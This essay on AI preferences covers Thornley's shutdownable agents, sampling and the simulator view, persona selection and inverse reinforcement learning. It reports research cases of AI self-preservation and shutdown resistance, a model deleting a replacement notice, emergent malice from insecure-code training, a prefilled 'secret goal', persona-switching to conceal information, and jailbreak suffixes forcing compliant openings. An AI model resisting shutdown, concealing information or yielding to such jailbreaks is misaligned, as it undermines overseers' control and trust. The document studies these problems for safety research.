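*Why Be Random?*, by the philosopher Thomas Icard, describes the usual view in decision theory, which is that basing a decision on a coin toss is permissible only when the options look equally attractive. *Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that incomparable options are different, because a person who systematically randomises between them can make a chain of decisions that loses her money. Economists call this a money pump.

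Let A be a can of tomato soup, A+ the same can with a five-cent coupon, and B a can of mushroom soup. Anna prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either of them. When she has no ranking between two options, she tosses a coin. She starts with A+ in her basket, and a shop assistant makes her three offers.

1. The assistant offers to swap A+ for B. Anna has no ranking, tosses the coin and, if it comes up heads, swaps.
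2. The assistant offers to swap B for A. Again she has no ranking, and again heads means that she swaps.
3. The assistant offers to turn A into A+ for four cents. Anna prefers A+ by five cents, so she accepts.

If both coins come up heads, which happens a quarter of the time, Anna ends with what she had at the start, minus four cents. If the assistant repeats the offer whenever a coin comes up tails, she is certain to complete the circuit eventually. Each swap takes two offers on average and the last step takes one, so she loses four cents about every five offers for as long as the assistant keeps making them.

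An indifferent shopper would not lose money this way. If B and A were exactly equal for Anna, she would prefer A+ to B and refuse the first swap. This is why Danan finds that randomising can lose money when the options are incomparable but not when they are equal. The result is awkward for the view that one can select without preferring, because randomising is the natural way to do so.

Anna can avoid this by selecting deliberately. Suppose she adopts the rule of always taking mushroom over tomato, with or without a coupon. She makes the first swap, refuses the second and goes home with B, which she does not consider worse than the A+ she started with. She could also follow the opposite rule and refuse the first swap. Or she could keep whatever she has when she has no preference, though that rule doesn't help her choose when her basket is empty.

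An observer who infers preferences from behaviour will say that Anna now has a complete ranking, with B above A+ and A+ above A. In that sense the rule amounts to a preference, and the critic of picking seems to be right that a person can select without preferring only until someone exploits her, and then she has to behave as though she preferred something.

The case is less clear in the dispositional sense. Anna's rule is a disposition that guides what she takes, but she adopted it to avoid losing money, and the opposite rule would have served just as well. She has no preference between the two rules, so she has to pick one. If the assistant goes home and Anna knows that nobody will offer her any more swaps, she has no reason to keep following the rule. Someone who liked mushroom better would still take mushroom. On the dispositional view, a difference in preference consists of this kind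 of difference in what people would do in other circumstances.

Anna can also protect herself without ranking mushroom against tomato. She can toss her coin as before, except that she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. So after swapping A+ for B, she refuses A. If the assistant had offered her B or A at the start, she would still have tossed the coin.

Decision theorists call this kind of plan resolute choice, and some of them consider it irrational because it makes Anna's choice between B and A depend on what happened earlier. This objection is serious for a person, but Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it matters little for an artificial agent. Its designers need only know that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and that they can train it to do so.

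### An AI agent trained to lack a preference

Thornley came to the subject through the problem of making AI agents that let people switch them off. Most things an agent might want are easier to get if it keeps running. One could try to make the agent care equally about a short life and a long one, but if its preferences are complete, the slightest improvement to either would break the tie, as with Anna's identical cans. The agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off if the long life had improved, or to seek it if the short one had.

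Thornley proposes that an agent have incomplete preferences. He calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

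A person's lack of preference usually has limits. In Thornley's example, someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, with or without chocolate chips, would prefer the pistachio if the mint had raisins. The agent, however, is supposed to have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much either is improved or worsened.

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that do not choose at random. In the standard setting, an agent can always tell what state it is in, so there is always a best policy with no randomness, and a fully trained agent may do the same thing every time. Thornley therefore lowers the agent's reward when it repeats a trajectory length it has selected before, and prevents it from observing or remembering which lengths those were.

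A simplified case shows why both changes are needed. Suppose the agent runs twice and can have a long or a short life each time. Each run earns a reward of 1, except that the second earns only 0.9 if it has the same length as the first. If the agent selects the long life with probability p, the chance that the two lengths match is p² + (1 − p)², so the average reward for the second run is

1 − 0.1 [p² + (1 − p)²]

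This is 0.90 if the agent always selects the same length, 0.918 if p is 0.9, and 0.95, the maximum, if p is one half. An agent that remembered its first run could earn the full reward by alternating, without ever selecting at random, which is why the designers hide the past from it. Icard has argued that random choice can be rational for agents with limited memory, and here the designers impose that limit deliberately.

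Thornley and his co-authors tested the method on simple agents in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The reward counted coins as a share of the most that a run of that length could yield, so that agents did not get more reward merely for running longer. The researchers measured lack of preference by the entropy of the run lengths the agent selected. With two lengths, entropy is 1 bit for an even split and only about 0.08 bits for a split of 99 to 1, so it distinguishes an even choice from one that is random but lopsided. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random and to collect coins effectively within each length. Thornley says that the method works well in this setting, which is very different from that of an agent with internet access and an understanding of its own situation.

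His 2025 paper covers the theory of more capable agents, whose actions change only the probabilities of different outcomes. He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with the pattern of preferences he proposes maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Take an agent that wants only paperclips. If it does nothing, it has an even chance of a short life with 10 paperclips or a long one with 100. Blocking the off switch would raise the chance of a long life to 90%, but would use up one paperclip either way. An ordinary maximiser compares an average of 55 paperclips with 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90, and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. Blocking the switch would leave it with 9 paperclips instead of 10 in a short life and 99 instead of 100 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

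Training may have given the agent a preference for variety, since the reward favours variety. The previous section's formula, which adds entropy to reward, would describe the agent that way. The coin-collecting agents alone can't settle this, because a preference for variety and a lack of preference lead to the same even split. Requiring the agent to give up coins for variety could help to distinguish the two. An agent that valued variety for its own sake should give up some coins to keep its lengths mixed, whereas one that merely lacked a preference about length should not. The second pattern matters for safety, because Thornley wants an agent that won't sacrifice anything to shift the odds between lengths in either direction.

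Even if the training works perfectly, the agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length. These preferences make it useful, for example when it prefers a larger balance in its user's bank account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have pointed out that the same pattern could be used wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within a context but none between contexts. Thornley adds that his agents' preferences are complete in deployment, because almost any action leaves some chance of every trajectory length and the agent can therefore compare its actions length by length. If such an agent wanted paperclips, it would keep making them as effectively as it could until someone switched it off.

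## The view that the simulator has no preferences and only its characters do

Thornley had to change his agents' rewards before they would choose at random. A language model that has only learned to predict text does so without such a change, because its network outputs probabilities and a separate step draws one word from them. Some researchers conclude that the simulator, meaning the trained model together with sampling, has no preferences, and that only the characters it writes about have them. "Preference" here means a disposition that guides behaviour, and the claim is mostly about preferences over the world rather than over wording.

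### Why the best prediction does not favour a can

Suppose that in the texts used for training, shoppers in Anna's position take the left can 60% of the time. The network reports a probability of q for "left" and 1 − q for "right". Its average penalty, known as the log loss, is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below 0.6, zero at 0.6 and positive above it, so the penalty has a single lowest point, at the true frequency.

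| Reported probability of "left" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

Reporting 0.99 gives the network a high average loss because "right" appears in the text four times in ten, and each time the loss is about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Scoring the network by the probability it gave to the word that actually came next would instead push it towards one can. Its average score would be 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so it would do best by reporting "left" with certainty. If shoppers took each can equally often, its average score would be one half whatever it reported, and no answer would be best. Under log loss, q = ½ would still be the only best answer, so the network never has to choose a can to predict well. This assumes that the prediction doesn't affect what shoppers do, since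 a self-fulfilling prediction can have several accurate answers.

### From scores to a single word

For every token it knows, the network computes a score, which can be any number. Software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can usually change. Suppose that "left" and "right" are the only candidates. If "left" scores 0.405 higher, it has a probability of 60% at temperature 1.

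| Temperature | Probability of "left" if it scores 0.405 higher | Probability of "left" if the scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 50% |

A low temperature exaggerates differences in score but has no effect on an exact tie. The program then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and, at temperature 1, writes "left" if the number is below 0.6. Restarting the generator from the same point gives the same can again.

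The same gap of 0.405 appeared when we derived rewards from Anna's choices, and temperature corresponds to the weight on entropy in that derivation. Changing the temperature affects how the program uses the network's estimate, but not the estimate itself.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

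The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of addition changes with the number of requests that a server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. Engineers often blame the parts of a processor that work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical results. After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations to use the same order for any number of requests, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic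 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same fix in SGLang, a program for running language models.

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The two continuations must have had nearly equal scores for such small errors to matter, and the number of other requests the server was handling decided between them. This matches Stone's description of picking, in which a cause unrelated to reasons determines the choice. The split of 992 to 8 therefore shows only how often rounding put "Queens" ahead in a near-tie, not how strongly the network favoured it.

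### How one draw binds the rest of the text

An arbitrary draw can have large effects later. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in models that reason at length before answering, tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect the accuracy of their answers.

This happens because each token becomes part of the text that the network has to continue. Once the network has written that Anna took the left can, it predicts the rest of a story in which she did. If her husband later asks which can she took, "the left one" is the likely answer, even though "right" was almost as probable as "left" before the word was drawn. Attackers exploit the same effect. Marks and colleagues describe strings of apparent gibberish that make an assistant begin its reply to a harmful request with words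 like "Sure, here's". After such an opening, the most plausible continuation is to comply.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate how little is settled before a language model generates its words. In the game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start, but a language model told to think of one without naming it only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose the answers so far leave a violin, a cello and a guitar as possibilities. If the user gives up, the model might name the violin. If the user regenerates that reply, the model might name the cello, whereas a player who had chosen the violin would name it both times.

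The model could avoid this by writing the object down in text that the user doesn't see, and many current assistants reason in such text before they reply. Even then, the model is committed because of what it has written. Likewise, if a story says only that Anna took one of the cans, there may be no fact about which one until somebody asks her and the model answers.

### Simulators and simulacra

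The best-known statement of the view is *Simulators* (2022), a post by a writer who uses the name Janus. AI safety researchers had spent years comparing three kinds of advanced AI, which the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises as agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argues that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, is a "simulator" rather than any of these, and calls the things it writes about "simulacra". GPT can write a character who pursues a goal, but the next prompt may call for one who wants the opposite. Although it can answer questions, it also continues fiction and reproduces people's mistakes.

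The post compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both the student who fails an exam and the one who passes. A student's failure doesn't show that the laws of physics haven't learned the material. Janus argues that the knowledge and goals that appear in a text likewise belong to whatever the model is simulating there. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own; predicting a weak chess player well, for example, requires predicting the blunders.

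Some people prefer to describe the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text or play roles. Janus replies that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off, and that prediction training rewards none of this. Suppose that stories continue predictably after the shopper takes the left can, with a later penalty of 0.1, and unpredictably after she takes the right one, with a later penalty of 1. An agent that wanted easy text would write "left" more often, because raising its share from 60% to 80% would reduce the average later penalty from 0.46 to 0.28. In training, however, people have already written the rest of the story, so giving "left" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6 doesn't make later words easier to predict. It only raises the average penalty for the current word from 0.673 to 0.778, and training pushes the probability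 back down.

Training methods that judge a system on its own output can have the opposite effect. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Janus mentions one such network that always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. A text-writing version might steer conversations away from subjects it handled badly, and Janus would be willing to call such a system an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

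This argument is about what training rewards, and a network might still learn something else. Janus allows that GPT could come to care about the consequences of its output through some failure of training, though it isn't clear that GPT would then care about predicting text. Training also adjusts the computation at each word partly to help predict later words. This rewards the network for preparing for the rest of the text, but not for changing what that text will be.

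In the comments on *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka objects that the word "simulator" has misled people about what goes on inside a model. He borrows an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A list online might give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes. The model's task can therefore be much harder than the writer's, and its computation needn't resemble anything the writer did.

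Rohin Shah replies that he reads the post as making no claim about inner workings. He takes its advice to be to ask what process probably produced the text so far and what that process would write next, and he thinks this predicts base models fairly well. This reading preserves the post's account of behaviour. But if much of the computation does not simulate anyone, we can't learn everything the network is doing by understanding the characters, and we can't infer from the word "simulator" alone that the rest of the network has no aims.

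*Role-Play with Large Language Models* claims that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". On this view, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have led the model to play an unpleasant character rather than uncovered its true self. The model can play such characters because its training text contains people of every kind.

The paper is more cautious about the characters and says that they can appear to have preferences if the model plays them convincingly. Marks and colleagues are more willing to say that characters have beliefs, goals and values. The dispositional sense gives this some support. Suppose a story begins by saying that Anna hates mushrooms. In one continuation she passes over the mushroom soup, in another she picks the mushrooms off her pizza, and in a third she turns down a mushroom risotto. Her behaviour follows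 the same preference in circumstances that the opening never mentioned. The choice between identical cans is a different case. Anna ranks the cans equally and the simulator, on this view, does not rank them at all, so the word "left" expresses nobody's preference.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A sceptic might say that Anna doesn't exist, so her dislike of mushrooms can only be a disposition the model has when given that opening. The idea of goal agnosticism allows for this. Roughly, a system is goal-agnostic if we can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever its input. It may still behave as though it had many different preferences after particular prompts.

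A conditional preference is different from an outweighed preference. If Anna slightly dislikes croutons but chooses a soup that comes with them because she loves the soup, she still dislikes croutons. If a model writes a character who hates croutons after one prompt and one who loves them after another, the model need not have any attitude to croutons that persists across prompts.

A system without unconditional preferences can still be dangerous. In one thought experiment, a machine has a switch that runs InertBot, which does nothing, in the left position and DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can, in the right. The machine has no unconditional preference about the world, because it pursues nothing when the switch is on the left. But if anyone moves the switch to the right, DevilBot will probably prevent them from moving it back. A stricter definition of goal agnosticism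 therefore also requires that the system be extremely unlikely to act like DevilBot by default. The chance should be closer to that of guessing a long password than to one in a thousand.

With a language model, the prompt acts as the switch, and it has an enormous number of positions. The hope is that very few of them produce a DevilBot and many produce something useful.

The argument that prediction training produces a simulator without preferences relies on the variety of the training text. If a network learns to predict only one chess player, we could reasonably describe it as wanting to win at chess. But if the training text also includes games of antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces, a network that still tended to protect its queen in those games would predict them badly, and training would correct it. When the text also includes recipes, weather records and arguments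 from opposing sides of many disputes, few preferences could influence all the predictions without making many of them worse.

The argument works best against preferences that would often make the network's predictions less accurate. It has less force against a preference that rarely affects how the network predicts the training text, because training then has little to correct. The variety of the text also matters less for preferences that almost all the writers share, so a network that learned only from people might keep them.

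### The Assistant as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* is mainly about base models, but most people use assistants that have also had post-training. Marks and colleagues extend the view to these assistants with the persona selection model. In this model, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the personas the network can already simulate, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

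This explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training appears to have led the network to simulate a malicious Assistant. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the models do not change in this wider way, because the Assistant is then only doing what it was asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages the child to act well rather than to bully.

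In another example, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that any part of post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. The network seems to have completed the phrase with a secret goal that an AI character might plausibly have.

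Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Under the persona selection model, the statement that Claude prefers not to help with harmful requests describes the Assistant. The statement is informative because it helps predict other things, such as that the Assistant would not want its developers to retrain it to comply.

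Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. This extends the view in *Simulators* to assistants. At the other extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals.

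### Whether the sampler's selections count

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* defines the simulator to include the sampler. The network may only estimate probabilities, but the whole system writes "left", so under that definition defenders of this view can't say that the selection happens outside the simulator.

Defenders of this view can answer that selecting something is not enough to show a preference for it. A lottery machine selects a ball without preferring it, and even people can pick one of several identical things without preferring it to the others. Which word the model writes depends on the probabilities and a random number, and neither need depend on what would happen to any cans of soup if the model wrote "left".

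This reply works less well for a strong, stable tendency. Suppose the model continues "a can of tomato" with "soup" 99% of the time, even when someone changes the characters, the shop and the style of the story. That looks like a disposition about wording, and on a broad enough definition it is a preference for realistic text. Janus would say that this is like attributing to physics a wish to obey its own laws. Calling the tendency a preference predicts nothing new unless the model also does something to make its text more predictable, so the comparison gives us a reason not to bother. But it does not show that the tendency isn't a preference, so the claim that a simulator has no preferences of any kind is too strong. The narrower claim that a base model has no preferences about the world is easier to defend, because its training gave it no reason to favour one outcome over another.

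### Characters that act on the world

Suppose the model is acting as Anna in her online grocery account, and the prompt says she always keeps ten cans of soup at home. When only six are left, the model orders four more. The preference may belong to a character, but the shop still charges a real card and delivers the soup.

Defenders of the view largely accept this. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* concedes that once role-play has real effects, it matters much less whether an agent acts for itself or plays a character who does. *Simulators* cites a similar warning that a model's actions can have the same consequences as a dangerous agent's even if the model does not care about those consequences. Goal agnosticism also does not protect against a user who writes the prompt for DevilBot, whether deliberately or carelessly.

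The view does change how we should expect such an agent to behave. If the preferences belong only to the character, the simulator has no reason to protect the character. Janus observes that GPT may let an ambitious villain fail because stories often go that way, and that it shows no sign of minding when a scene ends and the character disappears. Replacing the prompt also replaces the goals, whereas an agent with fixed goals would keep them under every prompt.

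The character might resist, though, by trying to influence the model's prompt. Janus notes in passing that a simulated character could try this if it understood its situation. This would be easier if the model could save notes and read them in later sessions, since the character could write down its aims and have them reappear in the next prompt. Its goals would still depend on the text, part of which it would have written itself.

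### What post-training may change

Janus's argument relies on the fact that prediction training doesn't sample the model's output and evaluate the consequences. Post-training often does, so the argument doesn't establish that a post-trained simulator has nothing to gain from the effects of its output.

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a message in which a user says a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the model gets. In one version, heads meant a dice problem of a kind Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

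The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts, combining five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and swapping which task went with heads. The post-trained model consistently gave a much higher probability to the outcome tied to the preferred task, while the base model typically stayed close to 50%. The post-trained model therefore forecast a fair coin very poorly. Its average log loss was about 2.25, counting only the answers "heads" and "tails", compared with 0.69 for an even split.

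This is strong evidence that the post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor, but it is less clear what the model has become. If it is a shoggoth, the network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences. Or it may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other characters, as a novelist's characters can begin to sound alike. The result fits all three explanations, and Marks and colleagues don't claim that it shows which is right.

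Other observations suggest that the change is limited. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting of a conversation, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. A network with strong goals of its own would have had little reason to do this. Studies also find that most of the networks' internal features are the same before and after post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often relate to behaviour such as refusing requests. But even a small share of new features could matter a great deal, and researchers don't know what all of them do.

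A system could also have a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, yet the system reliably conceals information it has. Similarly, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch between personas until one holds the user's attention, even if no persona cares about engagement. In the dispositional sense, such a model could have a preference about its users that belongs to none of its characters.

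Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters will still account for most goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the network already has, and adapting an existing persona is probably easier than developing a new kind of agent from nothing. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their initial training text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Networks that start with no knowledge of human games can also learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character to build on.

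Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals outside their characters. Developers expanded post-training considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate that year, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

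## The view that imitating people brings preferences with it

In this section, "preference" again means a disposition that guides behaviour, except in discussions of feelings. Varied training text does little to rid a network of preferences that almost all writers share, such as the wish to stay alive. Some AI safety researchers therefore fear that a system that learns to imitate people will pick up human drives.

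People who defend this view often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that a good imitator has to represent people's preferences. The second is that it has to act on a person's preferences while imitating that person. The third and strongest is that it comes to have preferences of its own, which guide it whoever it is imitating. Suppose Anna hates mushrooms. A model represents her dislike if its network encodes the dislike and this information affects the text it produces. It acts on the dislike if it removes mushroom soup from the basket while running her grocery account. It has the dislike itself if it also steers other customers away from mushrooms, including those who love them.

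### Representing what people want

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. A writer's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and they choose words to carry it out. A language model is given only the words, but to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", it has to predict what else a person with that odd belief would think.

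Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state early in an article still identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average state for one type of author, it wrote statements of that type 89% of the time. Andreas denies that the network as a whole is an agent, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

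That experiment concerned beliefs. Andreas's example of something closer to a preference is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The network had never seen the star ratings, but this unit alone predicted with 92% accuracy whether they were favourable. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by holding the unit at its highest or lowest value.

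His evidence about goals is weaker. It comes from an experiment in which models answered questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. They answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fewer than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. So describing someone's goal changes what a model writes, but the experiment did not test whether the network represents that goal internally. The more recent *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that a classifier can tell good answers from bad ones using only a language model's internal states, though a good answer may not be what a particular person wants.

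Andreas himself says that these experiments found only limited aspects of belief and desire, each useful for a specific task. Some imitation needs even less. A network can imitate Anna's choice between two identical cans by picking each one half the time, whatever information it has about her tastes. A system can also represent a preference without sharing it, just as a store detective needs a good idea of what shoplifters want.

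### Inferring a reward from what people write

A more ambitious argument is that any network that predicts text well already contains a measure of what the writers wanted. This argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns behaviour that earns more reward, which is a number for how well it is doing. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, assuming that the people who produced the behaviour earned nearly as much of that reward as possible.

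Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a common version of the method chooses among them by comparison. For each candidate reward, it finds the policy that scores highest on that reward plus a bonus for randomness. It then adjusts the reward so that people's behaviour scores as well as possible relative to that policy. The bonus keeps the method from assuming more about people than the data show.

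Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated language model training as imitation and used inverse reinforcement learning to extract rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that we can calculate the reward from the scores a trained network gives to each token, without having to search for it.

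Their derivation uses a quantity Q(s, a), the total value of choosing token a after text s, counting everything that follows. One form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the Q that makes

Q(s, a) − V(s), with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a′),

as large as possible on average over the text that people wrote. The sum runs over every token a′ that could come next. But Q(s, a) − V(s) is also the logarithm of the probability that a network with scores Q would give to a at temperature 1. Ordinary training already makes this as large as it can, so the network's own scores can serve as Q.

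To get the reward for a single token, we subtract the value of what comes after it. If s′ is the text with a added, then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = ln p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add up these rewards over a whole answer, the V terms in the middle cancel, leaving the logarithm of the answer's probability plus V for the prompt, which is the same for every answer. Suppose the network continues "Anna buys" with "tomato soup" 54% of the time and "mushroom soup" 36% of the time. The reward for tomato soup is then higher by ln 0.54 − ln 0.36, or 0.405. This is the log p reward that we derived for Anna's cans, extended to whole texts. A reward of this kind always exists, so the derivation alone tells us little about what people want. The more interesting question is how well the reward works.

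Li and colleagues first used it to choose the better of two answers in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. With a small Qwen model, it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained for the purpose. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 91% on safety and 85% on chat, but only 57% on maths, 53% on code and 49% on the hardest pairs. The Qwen model had been through post-training, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone is enough.

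Prompts also changed the reward. When Li and colleagues prompted the model with an academic point of view, the answer that suited academics received the highest reward 77% of the time. With a prompt about entertainment, that fell to 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the model represents the preferences of several kinds of people and that the prompt selects among those preferences.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on its own reward. Its average score on five sets of maths problems rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They explain the gain by the way errors build up. A model that copies people token by token may make a small mistake, have to continue a text that no person would have written, and then make larger mistakes. If an answer is ten times as long, their bound on the resulting loss is a hundred times as large for the imitator but only ten times as large for a network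 trained on the reward. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the trained network already scores as high as it can on that reward.

The procedure can also make a model worse at imitating people. If Anna takes the left can 60% of the time, a network that pursues only this reward will take it every time. Li and colleagues warn that a model may also reward itself for falsehoods and prejudices common in its training text.

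Supporters of this view accept that nobody can recover the true reward, even from complete knowledge of what people do. One reason is that if we add 5 to the score of every possible next token after some piece of text, the probabilities stay the same, but 5 units of reward move from the last token of that text to the token that follows. The probabilities sum to one both before and after this change, so that requirement can't determine which reward is right, although *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that it anchors the reward.

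Li and colleagues do prove that the extracted reward ranks pairs of answers much as the true one would, provided the network's probabilities are close enough to those of the writers. This guarantee weakens as answers get longer. If the largest error in any token's log probability is 0.01, the two rewards could imply probabilities that differ by up to 50 percentage points for whether a person prefers one 100-token answer to another. For 1,000-token answers, the guarantee no longer limits this difference.

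Inverse reinforcement learning also doesn't show whose reward it has found. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies it to a post-trained model's output to reconstruct the goals of the model's training. Li and colleagues treat human writers as the experts, so the reward they extract is supposed to be the writers'. We could use similar calculations to attribute a reward to either the training or the writers. To show that the network itself has a goal, we would need to see it work towards that goal, for example by finding another route when someone blocks the usual one.

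### Acting on drives learned from text

Bengio and colleagues argue that a network trained to imitate what people write will plausibly imitate human drives too. They think post-training, which rewards what evaluators like, makes this worse.

While the imitation lasts, the system has to behave as though it had the preference. A model that plays Anna and orders mushroom risotto is imitating her badly. The imitated preference has real effects once software carries out what the model writes, as with the soup that the model ordered through her grocery account. Suppose a company has a model act as an office worker with access to email and files, and the model reads a message saying that another system will replace it that afternoon. If the worker deletes the message in 1% of comparable stories about people, a model that samples faithfully will delete it about 1% of the time. Over 100,000 such situations,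 it will delete about 1,000 real messages, and it may have no lasting wish to keep the job.

Unlike most preferences, self-preservation is something a prompt writer rarely has to mention. Readers have to be told that Anna hates mushrooms, but they assume that she would rather not die. An imitator is therefore likely to give this drive to almost any human character by default. Human workers with the same drive have limited power to avoid dismissal, which is why Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that combine human-like drives with superhuman abilities.

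Proponents of this view cite growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, try to preserve themselves and resist being switched off. This is evidence about behaviour, and imitation is only one possible cause of it. The resistance to shutdown they mention occurs when a system has an unfinished task. A system that had learned only to finish tasks would also have a reason to resist, since it can't finish a task once it is off.

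The two explanations make different predictions. If the system is imitating a fear of death, its resistance should be stronger when it plays a frightened clerk than when it plays a monk who has made peace with dying, and base models should resist too. If the cause is a reward for finishing tasks, the resistance should increase with that kind of training and persist when the character changes.

A system that predicts what people will do without imitating them avoids the problem. If 1% of workers would delete the message, the system could report that figure without deleting the message. Bengio and colleagues hope to build such a system by training it to explain why people express goals, instead of training it to continue their text.

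### Wants that come from training for success

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that imitating people makes a system human-like inside. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She has to know each of them as an individual, but she doesn't get drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse one person with another.

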